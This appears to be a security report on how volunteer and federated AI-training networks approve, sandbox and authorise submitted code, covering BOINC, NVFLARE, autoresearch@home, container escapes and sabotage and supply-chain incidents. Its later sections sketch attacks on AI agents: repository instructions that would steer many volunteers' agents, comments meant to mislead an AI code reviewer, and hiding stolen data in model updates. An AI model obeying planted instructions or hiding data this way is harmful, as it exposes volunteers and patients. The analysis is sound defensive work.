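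mcostalba, in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, described how Stockfish's network handled this when Stockfish 3 came out. Every developer keeps a personal copy of the Stockfish source code online. When a developer creates a test, Fishtest takes the altered code from that copy. The volunteers' machines either compile it themselves or fetch a finished program from a separate build machine. The developer also chooses the length of the games, the opening positions and any special options for the engine. Only permitted users could create or manage tests, and each developer needed a login. The condition for lending a machine was quite different: it needed at least four processor cores.

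Under Fishtest's launch rule, developers needed permission to submit tests, but mcostalba mentions no second person who had to read their changes before they ran on volunteers' machines. OpenBench, a similar framework used for engines such as Ethereal, Laser and Weiss, requires approval for each test as well as each developer. An administrator enables a developer's account and can also make that developer an approver, who may approve tests written by others. Developers need someone else to approve their own tests unless the administrator has made them superusers. This exception makes sense for someone who sets up OpenBench alone. But if volunteers lend machines to that person's network, their safety depends on that developer's judgement and the security of a single password.

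An approver needs to read the makefile as well as the chess code. OpenBench's client builds each engine with the makefile in its source folder. A makefile lists the commands that turn source code into a program, but it can contain any other command too. The submitter's commands therefore run on a volunteer's computer before the engine starts.

OpenBench also requires each engine to analyse some positions and report how many steps its search took. Small changes to the engine usually alter this number, so an unexpected result can reveal that a machine has built the wrong version. But the check can't detect malicious code, because an engine that also copied the volunteer's files could still report the expected number.

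These networks mainly test engines, but they also do some tuning. Fishtest offered a method called CLOP, which plays games with different values for an engine's numerical settings to find those that win most. This is a small-scale form of learning from games, since it adjusts a few settings rather than the millions of weights in a neural network. OpenBench can also play large numbers of games, which a developer could use as training data, as KataGo does. Neither the description of Fishtest nor that of OpenBench mentions training a neural network on volunteers' machines. The approval problem is the same, because a training script and a chess engine are both programs that the host must run.

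### BOINC's offline key

A volunteer for BOINC, the volunteer-computing platform, doesn't judge individual programs. They choose a project, such as a search for new medicines, and their computer runs whatever programs that project sends. Anderson describes a safeguard that protects volunteers if an outsider takes over the server:

1. The project's staff finish a new version of a program and copy its files to a computer that is never connected to a network, for example on a USB drive.
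2. That computer, which they keep in a secure place, holds the project's private signing key. It computes a fingerprint of each file and signs it.
3. The staff carry the signatures back and put them on the server with the program.
4. Each volunteer's client checks the signatures after downloading the files.

An intruder on the server can't sign their own program because the key isn't kept there. Anderson calls this "a critical level of security". A project loses this protection if its staff don't follow the advice and keep the key on the server.

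The intruder still controls everything that needs no signature. BOINC projects don't sign the input files for jobs, so the intruder could give genuine programs useless data and waste the volunteers' electricity. If a program has a memory error, an altered input file might let the intruder run their own code through it. The intruder could presumably also tamper with returned results, or distribute an old signed program with a known flaw if the project can't revoke that program's signature.

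Signing by hand is slow, and some projects serve many scientists with different software. BOINC therefore allows a "universal app", a signed program that starts a virtual machine and loads the scientist's software from an input file. The project signs once and can then run any number of applications. However, an intruder on the server could replace the unsigned software. Anderson considers the danger small because the virtual machine can access only its own input and output files on the host. The intruder could still use the volunteer's processor.

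Researchers change their scripts constantly, so the people running a training project would be tempted to take the same shortcut. They could sign Python and PyTorch once and send each day's training script as an input file. The signature would then cover only software that everybody already trusts, and not the script, which a stranger might have written.

Cautious volunteers can approve programs themselves if the project publishes its source code. BOINC lets them compile their own version, and the server then sends them only jobs for that version. Few people would want to read and compile every update, so most rely on the project's reputation.

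Anderson's newer service, Science United, vets projects on volunteers' behalf. Volunteers choose areas of science, and the service automatically assigns their computers to approved projects. Anderson created it mainly because new projects struggled to attract volunteers, but it also helps people who can't tell a serious project from a fake one. Central vetting was feasible because only about 30 projects existed in 2018. The vetting covers each project as a whole, so the project's staff still decide which programs to sign. The list of approved projects needs as much protection as a signing key, because the client software follows it without requiring volunteers' confirmation.

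### Hospitals that can refuse

A hospital is responsible for its patients' records, so it can't easily leave decisions about training code to an outside service. In NVFLARE, each site makes its own decisions, and according to NVIDIA's security overview for version 2.7.2, the central server cannot override them.

The manual for NVFLARE 2.5 describes four roles. The Project Admin is responsible for the whole project, and an Org Admin manages one organisation's machines. Lead researchers conduct studies, while member researchers mostly observe them. Each organisation's policy file gives these roles rights on its own machines, with a separate right for each administrative command and one for custom code.

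An organisation can grant a right to everyone, nobody, a named person, the members of a named organisation or only its own staff. When a user issues a command, the site's software first checks for a rule about that command and the user's role. If there is none, it checks for a rule about the command's category, such as viewing information or managing jobs. If there is neither, it refuses the command. What a user may do depends more on the policy file than on the title of their role. For example, the manual describes members as unable to submit jobs, but its sample policy allows some of them to.

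NVFLARE checks a researcher's permissions twice. When the researcher submits a job, the server checks only whether its own policy lets that person submit jobs, and then stores the job. When the server later schedules the job, each participating site checks whether its own policy lets the researcher submit jobs and, if the job contains custom code, whether it lets them supply that code. The server may therefore accept a job that no site will run. The designers left the site checks until scheduling because some sites may be offline at submission, and because a job may be meant for whichever sites are available when it starts. Checking with every site in advance would also complicate the system.

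### One job at three hospitals

Suppose Dana, a lead researcher at Hospital A, has written a program that learns to find tumours in lung scans. She wants to train a model at three hospitals. A university runs the central server and lets lead researchers from any hospital submit jobs and supply their own training code.

| | Who may submit a job | Who may bring code | Extra check | Decision on Dana's job |
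|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Any lead researcher | Its own lead researchers | None | Runs it |
| Hospital B | Any lead researcher | Its own lead researchers | None | Refuses it |
| Hospital C | Any lead researcher | Lead researchers from A or C | A reviewer approves the exact files | Refuses it until the reviewer approves |

The server accepts the job on Monday and schedules it that night. Hospitals A and B have the same policy but reach opposite decisions, because Dana works for A.

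Hospital C trusts A's researchers enough to consider their code, but wants to read it first. This extra check follows a method from NVIDIA's blog post on version 2.3.2. The post warned that a site which accepted custom code under the default settings trusted outside researchers unconditionally. Their code could upload patient data to the internet, and it could change between submissions without anybody noticing.

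Under the new method, a reviewer reads the code and adds the fingerprint of each approved file to a list. When a job arrives, the site computes the fingerprints again and stops the job if any is missing from the list. The site checks them before creating any of the job's components, because a Python program can run hidden instructions while it creates an object, before training begins. C's reviewer approves Dana's files on Wednesday, and the job runs. On Thursday Dana corrects one line. A runs the new version at once, but C refuses it until the reviewer approves the change.

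NVIDIA's example code, offered only as a demonstration, fingerprints the job's configuration and every Python source file, but nothing else. If a hospital copied it and Dana's approved program loaded a pickle file, somebody could swap in a malicious one and all the fingerprints would still match. C should therefore include every file in the job, or forbid formats that can contain instructions.

Dana can also rewrite the job for Hospital B so that it uses only software already installed there and sends only a configuration file, which names the components to use and their settings. B's rule about custom code then no longer applies. A configuration file can still be dangerous, because it could name a standard Python component that starts other programs.

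NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection*, a page in the current manual, describes the protection against this. A job without custom code can use only the components on a site's allowlist, and fails if the site has no list. The list in a new installation leaves out model types and optimisers (the routines that turn gradients into weight changes), so B would probably have to review and add some before Dana's job could run. NVFLARE skips this check for jobs with permission to bring custom code, since those jobs can already run any code. NVIDIA adds that the list does not replace reviewing or confining jobs.

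### What the Project Admin can still do

Hospital B's refusal is less independent of the centre than it looks. The sample policy lets the Project Admin do anything on a site, which presumably includes bringing in code. A hospital that copies the policy unchanged gives that power to someone who may work outside the hospital.

Even a stricter policy relies on the Project Admin's honesty. Sites recognise users by their certificates, which also determine users' roles, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Study Support*. The Project Admin controls the root key used to sign these certificates. A dishonest Project Admin could probably issue one for a fictitious lead researcher at Hospital B, and B's software would treat that person as a member of staff.

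The Project Admin traditionally created everyone's private keys as well. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes a newer alternative in which participants create their own keys and the Project Admin only approves their certificates. The Project Admin then can't keep a copy of a real researcher's key, but can still certify an invented researcher. B can protect itself by connecting NVFLARE to its own staff login system. It should test the connection carefully, because NVFLARE allows an action to proceed if an added check returns no result.

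A flaw in the approval software can have the same effect as a dishonest administrator. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24178* describes such a flaw in the NVFLARE Dashboard, the website where people register and the Project Admin approves them. In versions before 2.7.2, an attacker could bypass the Dashboard's authorisation without logging in, and might then be able to run code.

The four systems divide these powers as follows.

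| | Who may lend a machine | Who may submit code | Who approves the code | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishtest at launch | Owners of machines with at least four cores | Permitted developers | Nobody separately: permission covers all of a developer's tests | The people who run the network |
| OpenBench | Anyone who registers | Developers with enabled accounts | An approver other than the author, unless the author is a superuser | The administrator of each network |
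| BOINC | Anyone who opens an account with a project | The project and the scientists it serves | The holder of the signing key, for programs but not input files | Each project |
| NVFLARE | Organisations that the Project Admin admits | Users whom the server's policy allows | Each site, for its own machines | Each organisation, for its own machines |

NVFLARE is the only one of the four in which machine owners write the rules about submitted code. BOINC volunteers can leave a project or compile its programs themselves, but they have no say in what the project signs.

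### When AI agents write the code

OpenBench's approvers and Hospital C's reviewer can do their jobs only if code arrives slowly enough for a person to read it. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the change if the model improves. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Red Hat (2026) ran the same kind of agent on a company cluster, where it completed 198 experiments and kept 29 changes without human intervention.

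Karpathy's agent worked alone, but autoresearch@home connects many such agents across volunteers' machines. Each agent reads the best result so far, changes the training program, runs it on its owner's graphics card and publishes the outcome. When a change beats the current record, every other agent starts from the new version. In *Autoresearch@home*, Baggio invites "any agent on the internet" to join and imagines hundreds or thousands of them.

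Older networks separate the people who lend machines from those who submit code, but here everyone who lends a machine also submits code through their agent. The announcement describes only one check on participants, an email to confirm that a real person is behind each agent. It doesn't describe anyone reading a winning program before other volunteers' machines run it. An attacker could publish a program that trains the model well and also copies files from every computer that adopts it. The program might not even need to improve training, since the attacker could report a false score. Other volunteers could detect the false score by repeating the experiment, much as BOINC projects compare results from different computers, but they would have to run the attacker's program to do so.

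Volunteers join by telling their agent to read the project's online repository and follow the instructions there. Anyone who can edit those instructions can therefore direct the agents on many people's computers without submitting a training program.

In *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (No Priors podcast, 20 March 2026), Karpathy said he wanted to use untrusted computers across the internet, and compared the idea to volunteer projects such as Folding@home. But he warned that running arbitrary code from anyone who sends it is "very sketchy", and said a trusted group of machines would need to verify what the untrusted ones found. Someone might try 10,000 ideas to find one that works, he argued, but the verifiers would have to test only that one.

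His argument holds for the score, because a verifier can train the model once with the new program and measure the result. Safety is much harder to test, because a program can behave perfectly during the test and copy files a week later on somebody else's machine. Verifiers also take the first risk, since they have to run each candidate before anyone knows what it does. Operators who accidentally leave a Ray dashboard exposed also let strangers run unvetted code on their machines.

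### Can people still approve everything?

Human reviewers can't keep up if they have to check every experiment. Suppose the lab with 50 volunteers lets each of them run an agent as fast as Karpathy's, which averaged 350 experiments a day. The agents would produce 17,500 programs a day. If each program takes ten minutes to review, the lab would need about 365 reviewers working eight-hour days. Well before the workload got that large, tired reviewers would start approving programs they hadn't read.

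Most of those programs never need to leave the machine where an agent wrote them, so the lab could review only the ones it wants to share. If one experiment in 35 succeeds, as in Karpathy's test, the lab would have 500 programs to review each day and need ten or eleven reviewers. At Red Hat's rate of 29 in 198, it would have about 2,560 programs and need more than 50 reviewers. The real number of programs should be lower, because each would have to beat the best result from all 50 agents and not just its own agent's previous best, but there would still be too many for four researchers to review.

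The lab could have another AI model review all 17,500 programs, and it would probably catch careless mistakes and crude attacks. But attackers could test their programs on a similar model until one passed, and they could add comments meant to mislead the reviewer. It would be safer to let the AI reviewer reject programs but not approve them on its own.

A lab could be more restrictive and let agents share only settings, not programs. An agent could propose a different number of layers or a different step size, and the lab's own program would check that each value was within a permitted range. No stranger's code would move between machines, and nobody would have to read the proposals. However, the agents could no longer share new training methods, which may be the most valuable things they find.

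If the lab does want new methods, it can limit how often it adopts them. All the agents could start each week from the same approved program, and on Friday a researcher could read the best candidate and sign it. The lab would need only one review a week however many agents took part, but an improvement found on Monday wouldn't reach the other volunteers until the weekend. Karpathy's whole training program has only about 630 lines, so a researcher could read it in an afternoon. The programs that train the largest models are far longer, so a reviewer would have to concentrate on the changes and trust the rest.

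## How can a host confine training code it did not write?

A researcher who reads every changed line of a training program can still miss something harmful, and probably hasn't read the libraries it loads. Approved code therefore still needs to be confined, to limit the damage if the reviewer made a mistake. The host's owner sets up a sandbox with the files, devices and connections the job needs, and as little else as possible. The sandbox must be in place before the host compiles anything, because submitted code can include its own build commands, as OpenBench's makefiles do.

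### A separate account

Volunteers for Fishtest, Stockfish's testing network, can confine the engines they test to a separate account on their computer. Stockfish's setup script for Ubuntu Linux creates this account "for security reasons" and runs the worker there, so an engine under test can't open files that only the volunteer's own account may read. Volunteers can instead follow a shorter set of instructions, which starts the worker from whatever account they are using.

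Buildbot's *Worker Setup*, a guide for people who lend machines to compile and test software, also recommends a separate account, because "possibly-unknown contributors" may run arbitrary code on those machines.

A malicious job in such an account can still use the network and the processor, and read any file open to all accounts. If the operating system has an unpatched flaw, the job may be able to gain administrator rights. It can also access anything the new account owns. On Fishtest, that includes the worker program and a settings file that seems to contain the volunteer's Fishtest password, since the worker doesn't need it again after setup. A malicious engine could presumably read the password, or alter the worker to interfere with every later test.

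BOINC reduces this risk on Macs by using two accounts, apparently one for the client and another for the scientific programs. According to BOINC's *Security issues in volunteer computing*, those programs can't reach files outside BOINC's folder if the file permissions are set correctly. The client also stops jobs that use too much disk space, memory or processor time.

### Containers and the shared kernel

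A container gives a program its own folders and its own list of running programs, and the program can't see the host's other files unless somebody shares them with it. *BOINC client 8.2.1 ready for testing* (Anderson, 2025) calls Docker, the best-known container software, "the future of BOINC" because it is more efficient and easier to use than virtual machines. According to BOINC's release notes, a later Windows client no longer uses the virtual-machine program VirtualBox if Docker is present.

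The weakness of containers is that they share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs ask the kernel to do things through system calls, and a flaw in how it handles one of them may let a job escape from its container. (On Windows and macOS, Docker normally runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so an escaped job would first have to get out of that.)

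The software that sets up a container can have flaws too. Many training jobs depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. In 2024 Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a flaw in the toolkit that gave a malicious container full access to the host. NVIDIA fixed it 25 days after Wiz reported it, in version 1.16.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) describes another flaw, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, that let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. Version 1.17.8 fixed it, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a third flaw, which could also let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixed it.

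Wiz concluded that nobody should rely on containers as the only barrier. The later flaws support that advice, because even an owner who installed every update promptly was exposed until NVIDIA released the next fix.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, strengthens a container by putting a substitute kernel between the job and the real one. The substitute handles the job's system calls itself, and a filter restricts which calls it can make to the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over the substitute still has to find a flaw that they can exploit through the few calls the filter allows.

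Confinement layers don't always work together. On macOS, the container program Podman worked only from the account that had installed it, so BOINC's client, which ran under its own account, couldn't detect it. In April 2025, Anderson was still looking for a workaround.

### V-BOINC's virtual machine

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A job that takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine.

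McGilvary and colleagues built V-BOINC on this principle in 2013. The volunteer's ordinary BOINC client downloads a virtual machine instead of a scientific program. The virtual machine contains a small Linux system with a second BOINC client, which fetches jobs from the volunteer's chosen project, runs them and returns the results. If a job needs extra software, V-BOINC attaches it on a separate virtual disk, so a volunteer who changes projects only has to replace that disk. The virtual machine was a 207-megabyte download, which took about three minutes on an average British connection at the time.

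The protection slowed some work. In a test with a statistics program, loading the data took about twice as long as under ordinary BOINC, and the analysis took about three times as long. Nearly all the slowdown came from the virtual machine itself rather than V-BOINC's additions. One benchmark, which wrote a five-gigabyte file, ran faster. These results are from 2013, on a desktop computer with 3.8 gigabytes of memory, and none of the tests used a graphics processor, so they are a poor guide to how much confinement would slow a training job today.

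McGilvary and colleagues wrote that the sandbox solved volunteers' worries about untrustworthy programs, but they tested only its performance, not whether a malicious job could escape. They also gave the virtual machine its own address on the volunteer's network so that the inner client could contact projects directly. A malicious job couldn't open the volunteer's files through the host's disk, but it could try to reach the router or a shared folder on another computer, just as a stranger's laptop on the home network could.

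### Network access and stored passwords

The owner therefore has to restrict the network separately. It is safest to block every connection except those the job needs. Google Cloud's guide *GKE Sandbox*, which covers a service that runs customers' containers under gVisor, warns that sandboxed code may still reach databases, other containers and outside services. Each of these needs its own protection. The guide also recommends blocking the internal address where cloud machines look up information about themselves, because a malicious program could use it to learn private details of the project.

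Passwords and keys stored on the host determine how far an attacker can get after an escape. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) describe using the 2024 NVIDIA flaw against the cloud providers Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. The damage was minor at one provider. At another, the researchers reached further systems and alerted the security team, and at the third they could take over the whole service. They attribute the different outcomes to how each provider had built its service.

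*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, describes two of these cases. On Replicate's host, the researchers found a password for a central database that handled customers' requests to AI models. An attacker could have used it to read or interfere with other customers' prompts and results. DigitalOcean's host held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. The researchers reported the problems, and both companies worked with them on fixes. If each host had held only a key for its current job, the same escape would have exposed much less.

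### Why training is harder to confine

Training jobs need a graphics processor, which they reach through a driver that runs with the kernel's privileges. gVisor can't substitute for this driver as it does for the kernel. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it passes the job's requests to the host's NVIDIA driver almost unchanged. gVisor allows only listed types of request, which blocks attacks on functions it doesn't support. It doesn't block attacks that exploit a flaw in a function that training needs, so the owner still has to keep the driver up to date.

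A virtual machine can avoid the host's driver by taking over the whole graphics card and running its own driver. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes this feature as experimental. It works only on Linux machines with Intel or AMD processors. Nothing else may use the card, so the feature won't work for a volunteer whose only graphics card also runs the screen.

Training code can also escape confinement by attacking the graphics card's memory. In April 2026, University of Toronto researchers published GPUBreach, an attack that starts from a graphics program with no special privileges. The program corrupts data in the card's memory, then exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the whole computer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* (2026). The IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory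 a device can access, doesn't stop this attack, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. Running the code in a virtual machine with its own driver might prevent it from taking over the host, since the bugs would then be in the virtual machine's driver and not the host's.

A month earlier, NVIDIA had promoted OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents, by saying that an agent with access to a graphics processor "cannot escalate privileges". OpenShell runs the agent under an ordinary account, limits it to listed folders and sends its outgoing connections through a program that enforces the owner's rules. These precautions are sensible, but GPUBreach needs only ordinary access to the graphics processor, so NVIDIA's claim looks too strong.

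Training also moves a lot of data. Large clusters often use RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. RDMA is fast because it bypasses the layer where a sandbox does its checking, and Google Cloud lists it among the features that may not work in its sandbox. Programs that read many small files may also run slowly in the sandbox, because each read involves system calls. Heavy legitimate traffic also makes theft harder to notice, since a few stolen megabytes would not stand out among gigabytes of updates.

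A job that lasts for weeks also gives an attacker more time to explore, and the owner may put off a driver update to avoid interrupting it. V-BOINC's snapshots let a job resume after an interruption, but each snapshot of the statistics program took about 31 seconds and 2.3 gigabytes of disk space. Most training programs already save their own progress, so the owner can stop the job at a save point, install the update and restart.

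### Permissions for one job

Hospital C's reviewer has approved Dana's program for finding tumours, and the hospital now has to decide how to run it. The program needs the lung scans, the current model and somewhere to put its updates. It doesn't need a network connection if the hospital's own software delivers the model to one folder and collects the updates from another.

| | Grant | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
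| Files | Read the selected scans and the current model; write to one output folder | Change the scans; open other patient records or staff files |
| Network | Nothing | The internet, the hospital's internal network and the cloud information address |
| Passwords and keys | None | The hospital's NVFLARE key, cloud credentials and staff logins |
| Graphics processor | One whole card, for calculations only | A card that another job is using; display functions |
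| Account | An ordinary account inside a virtual machine | Administrator rights on the host; control of the sandbox |
| Resources | Fixed limits on memory, disk space and running time | Programs that keep running after the job ends |

The hospital's software must reject anything in the output folder except a file of the expected size in a data-only format. If it loaded a pickle file instead, Dana's program could run code outside the sandbox.

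The updates could still carry patient data out. Suppose each update contains 100 million numbers, and the program hides information in the last binary digit of each one, which barely affects training. One update could then carry 12.5 megabytes, enough for about 25 images of half a megabyte each. Anyone who could read Hospital C's individual updates on the central server, and knew how the data was hidden, could recover the images. The hospital could erase those digits by rounding the numbers before sending them, but a program could be written to hide the data elsewhere. The sandbox has to let the updates out, so the hospital depends on the reviewer to notice that the program hides data in them.

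### Protection for the host, not the model

Confinement protects the host but not the model. If Dana's program produced poisoned updates, the hospital's software would still collect and send them. BOINC's security guide therefore recommends a separate account to guard against programs that abuse the volunteer's computer, and repeated calculations or other checks to guard against false results.

A sandbox also does not protect the job from the host's owner. According to the same guide, volunteers can easily use a debugger to read a project's data in their computer's memory.

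## What does authorisation fail to stop?

A volunteer can read a project's data from their own computer's memory without breaking into anything, because the project sent the data there. An operator who gives someone a permission has to trust them not to misuse it. The operator also has to assume that the right person is using the account and that the official software works as intended.

### An intern on ByteDance's machines

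In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with model training. His research team shared machines and storage, so he could log in to computers that ran his colleagues' jobs. He and his former colleagues still disagree about how much he did.

In its first public statement, on 19 October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had disrupted one of his team's training tasks, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. It said the incident had not affected the project or the company's business, and that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. In an internal notice on 5 November, described in iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance alleged that the intern had written and altered code to attack training jobs in June and July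 because he resented how the team shared its resources.

Later that month, a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Suing an intern for so much was unusual in China, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2024). A claim this large is hard to reconcile with the statement that the project was unaffected, though wasted computing time can be expensive even if a project recovers.

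People at ByteDance told iFeng that Tian at first denied the attacks and blamed another intern. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he admitted part of the accusation. He said he had used code that GPT helped him write to stop or freeze another intern's program about five times in ten days, because that intern was taking other people's computing resources and stopping their jobs.

Former colleagues published a much longer list of accusations the same afternoon. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their report but warns that it gives only one side and that Tian had not publicly answered its details. The former colleagues allege that the sabotage lasted from March to 30 July 2024, starting with LlamaGen, an image-generation project using fewer than 100 graphics processors, and moving on to a larger video project called Goku. They also say they found scripts in Tian's personal folder that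 reversed the direction of training, disguised gradient values, occasionally froze communication between machines and falsified file timestamps. Three people signed the report by name, and iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of them were joint first authors of the Goku paper. This is good evidence that the report came from the team, but it doesn't prove each accusation.

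The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites a report by Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, that he also had to forfeit his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeiture may not be an additional penalty. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was pending in mid-October 2026. Tian has admitted interfering with a colleague's jobs, but the months of disguised sabotage remain an allegation.

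If the allegation is true, it helps explain why the team took so long to find the cause. Suppose altered code freezes a job once in 10,000 steps on average. A researcher changes a setting, runs the job again for 1,000 steps and sees no fault. This would happen about 90% of the time even if the setting had nothing to do with the problem, because

$$0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.90$$

The job would have to run for about 30,000 steps before the chance of a misleading clean run fell to 5%. The colleagues say they spent weeks reading logs and repeating jobs on different machines, unable to tell whether the hardware, the data or the code was at fault. They also say that Tian attended the meetings where they tried to find the cause.

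By their account, the search ended when someone noticed strange changes to PyTorch's data-loading code on one machine. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had ever logged in. Those records would not have helped if everyone had shared a token, as with Ray. Even with separate accounts, a login record doesn't show who edited a file, so the accusation relies heavily on the scripts in Tian's folder.

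An automatic check of the installed software before each job might have found the altered file months earlier, provided the check ran from somewhere the team's members couldn't edit.

Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports a case similar to ByteDance's, in which an engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for sabotaging his employer's AI model. It was Beijing's first such criminal case, and he also had to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. The risk of prison may deter employees who know that their employer can identify them, but it does little to deter someone who joins a volunteer training run from another country under a nickname.

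### A real account in the wrong hands

Login records can also point to the wrong person. On 31 March 2024, users of the Python download site PyPI told its administrators that they had received messages confirming two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, on their accounts. They had not turned it on. PyPI concluded that someone had entered and changed the accounts without permission, but found no sign of tampering with existing packages. An intruder who sets up the second proof controls it, and could have used it to lock the owners out.

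Authorisation may not stop someone who steals a contributor's password. In the Bengali run's design, a copied pass is useless without Alice's private key, but a thief who learns her Hugging Face password can log in as Alice, create a new pair of keys and get a genuine pass for them. Short-lived passes don't help, because the thief can keep renewing them until Alice or the organisers notice.

Short-lived passes help if the thief copies only the private key and the current pass, for example from a backup of Alice's disk. That thief loses access when the pass expires, as long as renewal requires the password. But many clients store the password or a login token so that volunteers don't have to keep logging in, and a thief who copies the whole disk gets that too. A second proof of identity on a separate device protects Alice better, though she won't want to confirm a renewal every 15 minutes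 throughout the night. The operator could ask for it once a day, or only when someone registers a new key.

If someone steals a volunteer's account and sends bad updates, the operator will see the volunteer's name on them. The operator should block the account immediately, then help the volunteer recover it. The log doesn't prove that the volunteer sent the updates, and treating it as proof would lead the operator to expel an honest contributor without learning anything about the thief.

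### Ten accounts, one person

A person with several accounts doesn't need to steal anything. To control a share $s$ of the accounts in a run with $h$ honest ones, an attacker needs

$$k=\frac{s\cdot h}{1-s}$$

accounts. In the invented lab, an attacker facing 40 honest volunteers would need 40 false accounts to supply half of every average.

Duplicate accounts also matter when participants vote. Rangwala and colleagues describe federated systems in which participants vote on proposed changes to the model. One of these, BlockDFL, handled up to 200 participants. It builds on a classic voting protocol that tolerates dishonest participants only if they are less than a third of the total. In a simple vote among 200 accounts, one person with 67 of them could break that guarantee.

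Making registration slower for everybody is a poor defence. If each account takes ten minutes to open, the attacker spends 100 minutes on ten accounts, while the 40 honest volunteers together spend almost seven hours. A good check makes each extra account much harder for an attacker to open than the first one is for an honest person. The common checks differ greatly in this. The comparison here rests on reasoning, since the operators of these runs have not published measurements of the burden each check imposes.

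| What the operator requires | What ten accounts cost an attacker | What one account costs an honest volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| A working email address | Perhaps half an hour, or less with a script | About a minute |
| A username already known in the community | Months of believable activity under ten names, or the price of ten old accounts | Nothing for an established member; a newcomer may have to wait |
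| An institution's confirmation | Ten accomplices on its staff, or one careless or dishonest administrator | A short request for staff; impossible for most hobbyists |
| A legal identity check | Ten willing people, or forged or stolen documents | Several minutes and a loss of privacy; impossible for people without accepted documents |

An email check mostly catches typing mistakes. Checking for a known username protects much more and takes little effort, so it was a sensible choice for the Bengali run. It protects less if an attacker has prepared accounts long in advance.

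Institutions can usually tell their own staff apart, but the operator has to trust whoever confirms the names. A dishonest administrator could confirm any number of invented researchers. A federation of hospitals can limit the damage by giving each hospital a fixed share of the average, however many accounts its staff hold.

Legal identity checks are the hardest to cheat on a large scale, but they also place the greatest burden on honest people. Some of the contributors whom the INTELLECT-1 report thanks by nickname might have stayed away if the company had asked for a passport. The operator would also have to protect its copies of identity documents, which could be more valuable to a thief than the model. Even a perfect check shows only that ten accounts belong to ten people, who could still be friends working together.

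### The tampered Bittensor package

In 2024, a thief stole from users of Bittensor, a decentralised AI project with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Stronger identity checks would not have helped, because the victims installed the thief's code themselves and the thief never needed to join as a participant.

Users got Bittensor's software from PyPI, where the project publishes it. On 22 May 2024, someone used leaked PyPI credentials to upload a false version 6.12.2 before the official one came out, according to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), an account by developers who helped with the response. The attacker had changed only three functions, all in the file that handled users' wallets.

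A Bittensor user keeps the key to their tokens encrypted, and the software decrypts it to make a transfer. The fake version then sent the decrypted key to the attacker's server, so encryption didn't protect users. Coinlive, relaying a statement from the Opentensor Foundation, which runs the project, reported that the theft mainly affected people who had downloaded the package between 22 and 29 May and then moved or staked their tokens.

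The attacker waited about six weeks before using the keys. The Foundation said the withdrawals began at 7:06 p.m. UTC on 2 July. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) put the loss at $8 million, and Web3 Is Going Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* put it at around 32,000 TAO. The Foundation noticed unusual activity after 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes later, it put the machines that validate transactions behind a firewall, which stopped all transfers on the network. It also removed the false package from PyPI, and Manifold and another team trapped some of the stolen money.

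An allowlist of people would not have helped, because the victims were legitimate users who would have been on it. PyPI keeps a list of who may publish each package, but the attacker had valid publishing credentials.

The same attack on a training run could be worse than a single theft, because a tampered client could copy every contributor's private key and login, and the attacker could then act as all of them. In the lab, the attacker could control every update even if all 50 volunteers were honest and correctly identified.

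Signed releases partly close this gap. If the installed client accepts only updates signed with a key kept offline, as BOINC recommends, a stolen PyPI password isn't enough to replace the client. Signing protects first installations less well, because a new volunteer still has to obtain the correct public key.

A signature can't stop an attacker who controls whatever produces it. In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into official releases of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The project's automated publishing process produced signed records of where each release came from. PyPI (2024) explains that investigators could tell from these records that the first malicious releases had gone through the project's own process and hadn't been published with a stolen token. The records made the attack easier to trace but didn't prevent it, because the process had signed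 the malicious code.

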